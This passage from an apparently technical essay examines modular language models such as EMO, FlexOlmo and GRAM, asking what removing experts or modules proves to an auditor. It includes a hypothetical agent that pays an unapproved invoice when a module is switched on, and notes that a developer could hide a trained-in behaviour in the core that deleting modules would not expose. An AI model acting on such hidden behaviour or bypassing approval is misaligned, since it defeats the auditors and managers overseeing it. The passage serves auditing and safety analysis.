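
Wang and colleagues say this matches the standard model, which is roughly fair, though EMO does slightly worse on four of the five rows.

They then kept only the experts that the router used most for one subject. Across MMLU's exam subjects, keeping 25% of the experts lowered EMO's accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and keeping 12.5% lowered it by about 3. The same cuts lowered the standard mixture's accuracy by about 10 and 15 points. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so these drops left the standard model with little ability on the test. The groups of experts also corresponded to recognisable subjects, such as health, US politics, and film and music reviews.

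This test is the reverse of GRAM's. It keeps the experts for a subject and discards the others. This shows that the kept experts are enough for that subject, but not that the discarded experts can't handle it or that the kept ones can't handle other subjects. Wang and colleagues suggest that a developer could switch off the experts for a risky subject, but they did not test this. They also suggest that auditors could watch which experts a model uses. A model that answers a maths question with its creative writing experts might deserve a closer look.

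### Training the parts separately

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) trained each expert separately so that hospitals, publishers and other organisations could contribute to a shared model without sharing their data. Each organisation freezes the same public 7-billion-parameter model, then trains a copy of its feed-forward layers on the organisation's own data, with the frozen original running alongside. Each organisation also trains a vector r_i, which the router uses to score that organisation's expert on a token x as r_i · x. Combining the experts and their vectors gives a mixture of experts without joint training. The full version has eight experts and 37 billion parameters.

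Only the news expert was trained on the news collection, so deleting that expert removes all of the collection's influence on the model. This follows from the training procedure, so an auditor would not need to test it but would have to confirm that the developer followed the procedure.

Removing data doesn't necessarily remove an ability. When Shi and colleagues deleted the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same on most other tasks. But the public model, whose training data excluded news articles, scored 76.0 on writing news, compared with 80.7 for the complete model.

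The separately trained parts can also affect one another once they are combined. Each expert learns to compete with the public model for tokens, but never with the other experts. Suppose the public model scores 1.0 on some token, the maths expert 1.4 and the code expert 1.6. Both experts outscore the public model, as trained, but training never checked whether the code expert should outscore the maths expert. Shi and colleagues subtract a correction from each expert's score to reduce this problem.

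The results suggest that adding experts can still affect how the whole system performs. Going from four experts to eight lowered the score on five tests with written answers from 58.6 to 53.2, even though the original experts had not changed. The public model scored 58.8 in both evaluations, so harder questions probably don't explain the drop. Training the router a little more on public data raised both versions to 59.8. An auditor who had tested the four-expert model couldn't have assumed that the results would still hold after other organisations joined.

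Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) describes two later projects. Danish researchers replaced most of the full-sized experts with much smaller ones, and their best version, with less than a third of the parameters, did better than full-sized experts. Ai2's own BAR trains each new ability, such as using tools, separately after pretraining. This is one possible way around the problem of instruction-tuning a modular model, at least for models designed like this.

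### What clean removal proves

Suppose deleting a virology module makes a model bad at virology but leaves it good at everything else. Releasing the model without the module helps an auditor a lot, because the deleted weights can't affect the released model and the auditor doesn't need to know what they did. The auditor still has to test how much virology knowledge remains in the model, and whether the model can use information supplied in a prompt.

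If the module stays on, the experiment shows only that the model's virology depends on it, and the module may do other jobs as well. In one of Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a model with 700 million parameters learned 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", in 80 neurons in each of eight layers. These neurons were evidently used for much more than virology, because deleting them raised the loss by 1.69 on biology text and by 1.94 on general educational text.

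A short round of training on general text repaired most of the general damage. After further training on two biology documents, the loss on biology was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for general text. So the method ended up removing virology selectively, but someone who saw only the repaired model would misunderstand what the neurons had done in the original.

GRAM and SGTM avoid most of this damage by training the rest of the network with the removable parts off, so that it learns to work without them. A module can still act on general text when it is on, and Ward and colleagues warn that useful skills can also end up in the removable part.

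Clean removal also doesn't limit what a module passes to the rest of the network. A GRAM module can read everything in the residual stream and add to any part of it. In Roland and colleagues' story models, when the core had never trained on general text with a module on, switching one on lowered the compute ratio for general text from 0.98 to 0.87. The modules had learned only from their own topics, but they still interfered with predictions about other stories.

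With a moderate amount of such training, the ratio was about 0.93 whether a module was on or off. When a module was on for every batch of general text, the core came to rely on the modules, and deleting them lowered the ratio to 0.79. The moderate setting is the best of these, but switching a module on or off could still have a large effect on a rare input, even when the averages are equal.

Imagine that the bill-paying agent has a removable module for reading foreign invoices, and that it pays a bill whenever

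a + m ≥ 1

where a is 1 if a manager has approved the bill and 0 otherwise, and m is the module's contribution. Deleting the module sets m to 0. The agent can no longer read foreign invoices, it handles domestic ones as before, and it never pays an unapproved bill. The removal looks perfectly clean. But with the module on, an unusual invoice might raise m to 1, and the agent would pay it without approval. To rule this out, the auditor needs a contract for the module, such as a guarantee that m stays below 1 for every possible invoice. No removal experiment can supply that.

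Clean removal is also weak evidence that a developer is honest. An auditor who has the weights can repeat the deletion and check the scores, but the developer chose which examples to route to the module. If the developer trained a hidden behaviour into the core, deleting every module would leave that behaviour in place.

### Which requirements the methods meet

| Method | Boundary | Complete interface | Claims survive changes to other parts | Rule for combining claims |
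|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing and SGTM | Yes | Only after deletion | Untested | No |
| GRAM | Yes | Only after deletion | Partly, for average scores | No |
| EMO | Partly | No | Partly, for average scores | No |
| FlexOlmo | Yes | Only after deletion | For the origin of the data, but not for behaviour | No |

These methods help most with locating a module's boundary. A developer can give an auditor a list of the neurons in a GRAM module, so the auditor doesn't have to search for them or worry that different software would find different groups. EMO's individual experts are just as easy to locate, but the group that handles a subject depends on the sample questions and on how many experts the auditor decides to keep.

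For GRAM, the evidence on the third requirement is that virology scores held up when the other modules were on, but Roland and colleagues did not retrain one module and then check whether claims about another still held. Retraining the core would be a bigger problem, since every module depends on it. Wang and colleagues came closer to such a test when they trained 32 of EMO's experts separately and put them back into the full model. The full model improved, but it did not do as well as the 32 experts had alone.

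FlexOlmo has an advantage here because every expert works with the same frozen public model. When one organisation updates its expert, an auditor can confirm that the public model and all the other experts are unchanged. Outside the updated expert, only the routing of tokens has changed, so the auditor could start by checking the tokens that now go to a different expert.
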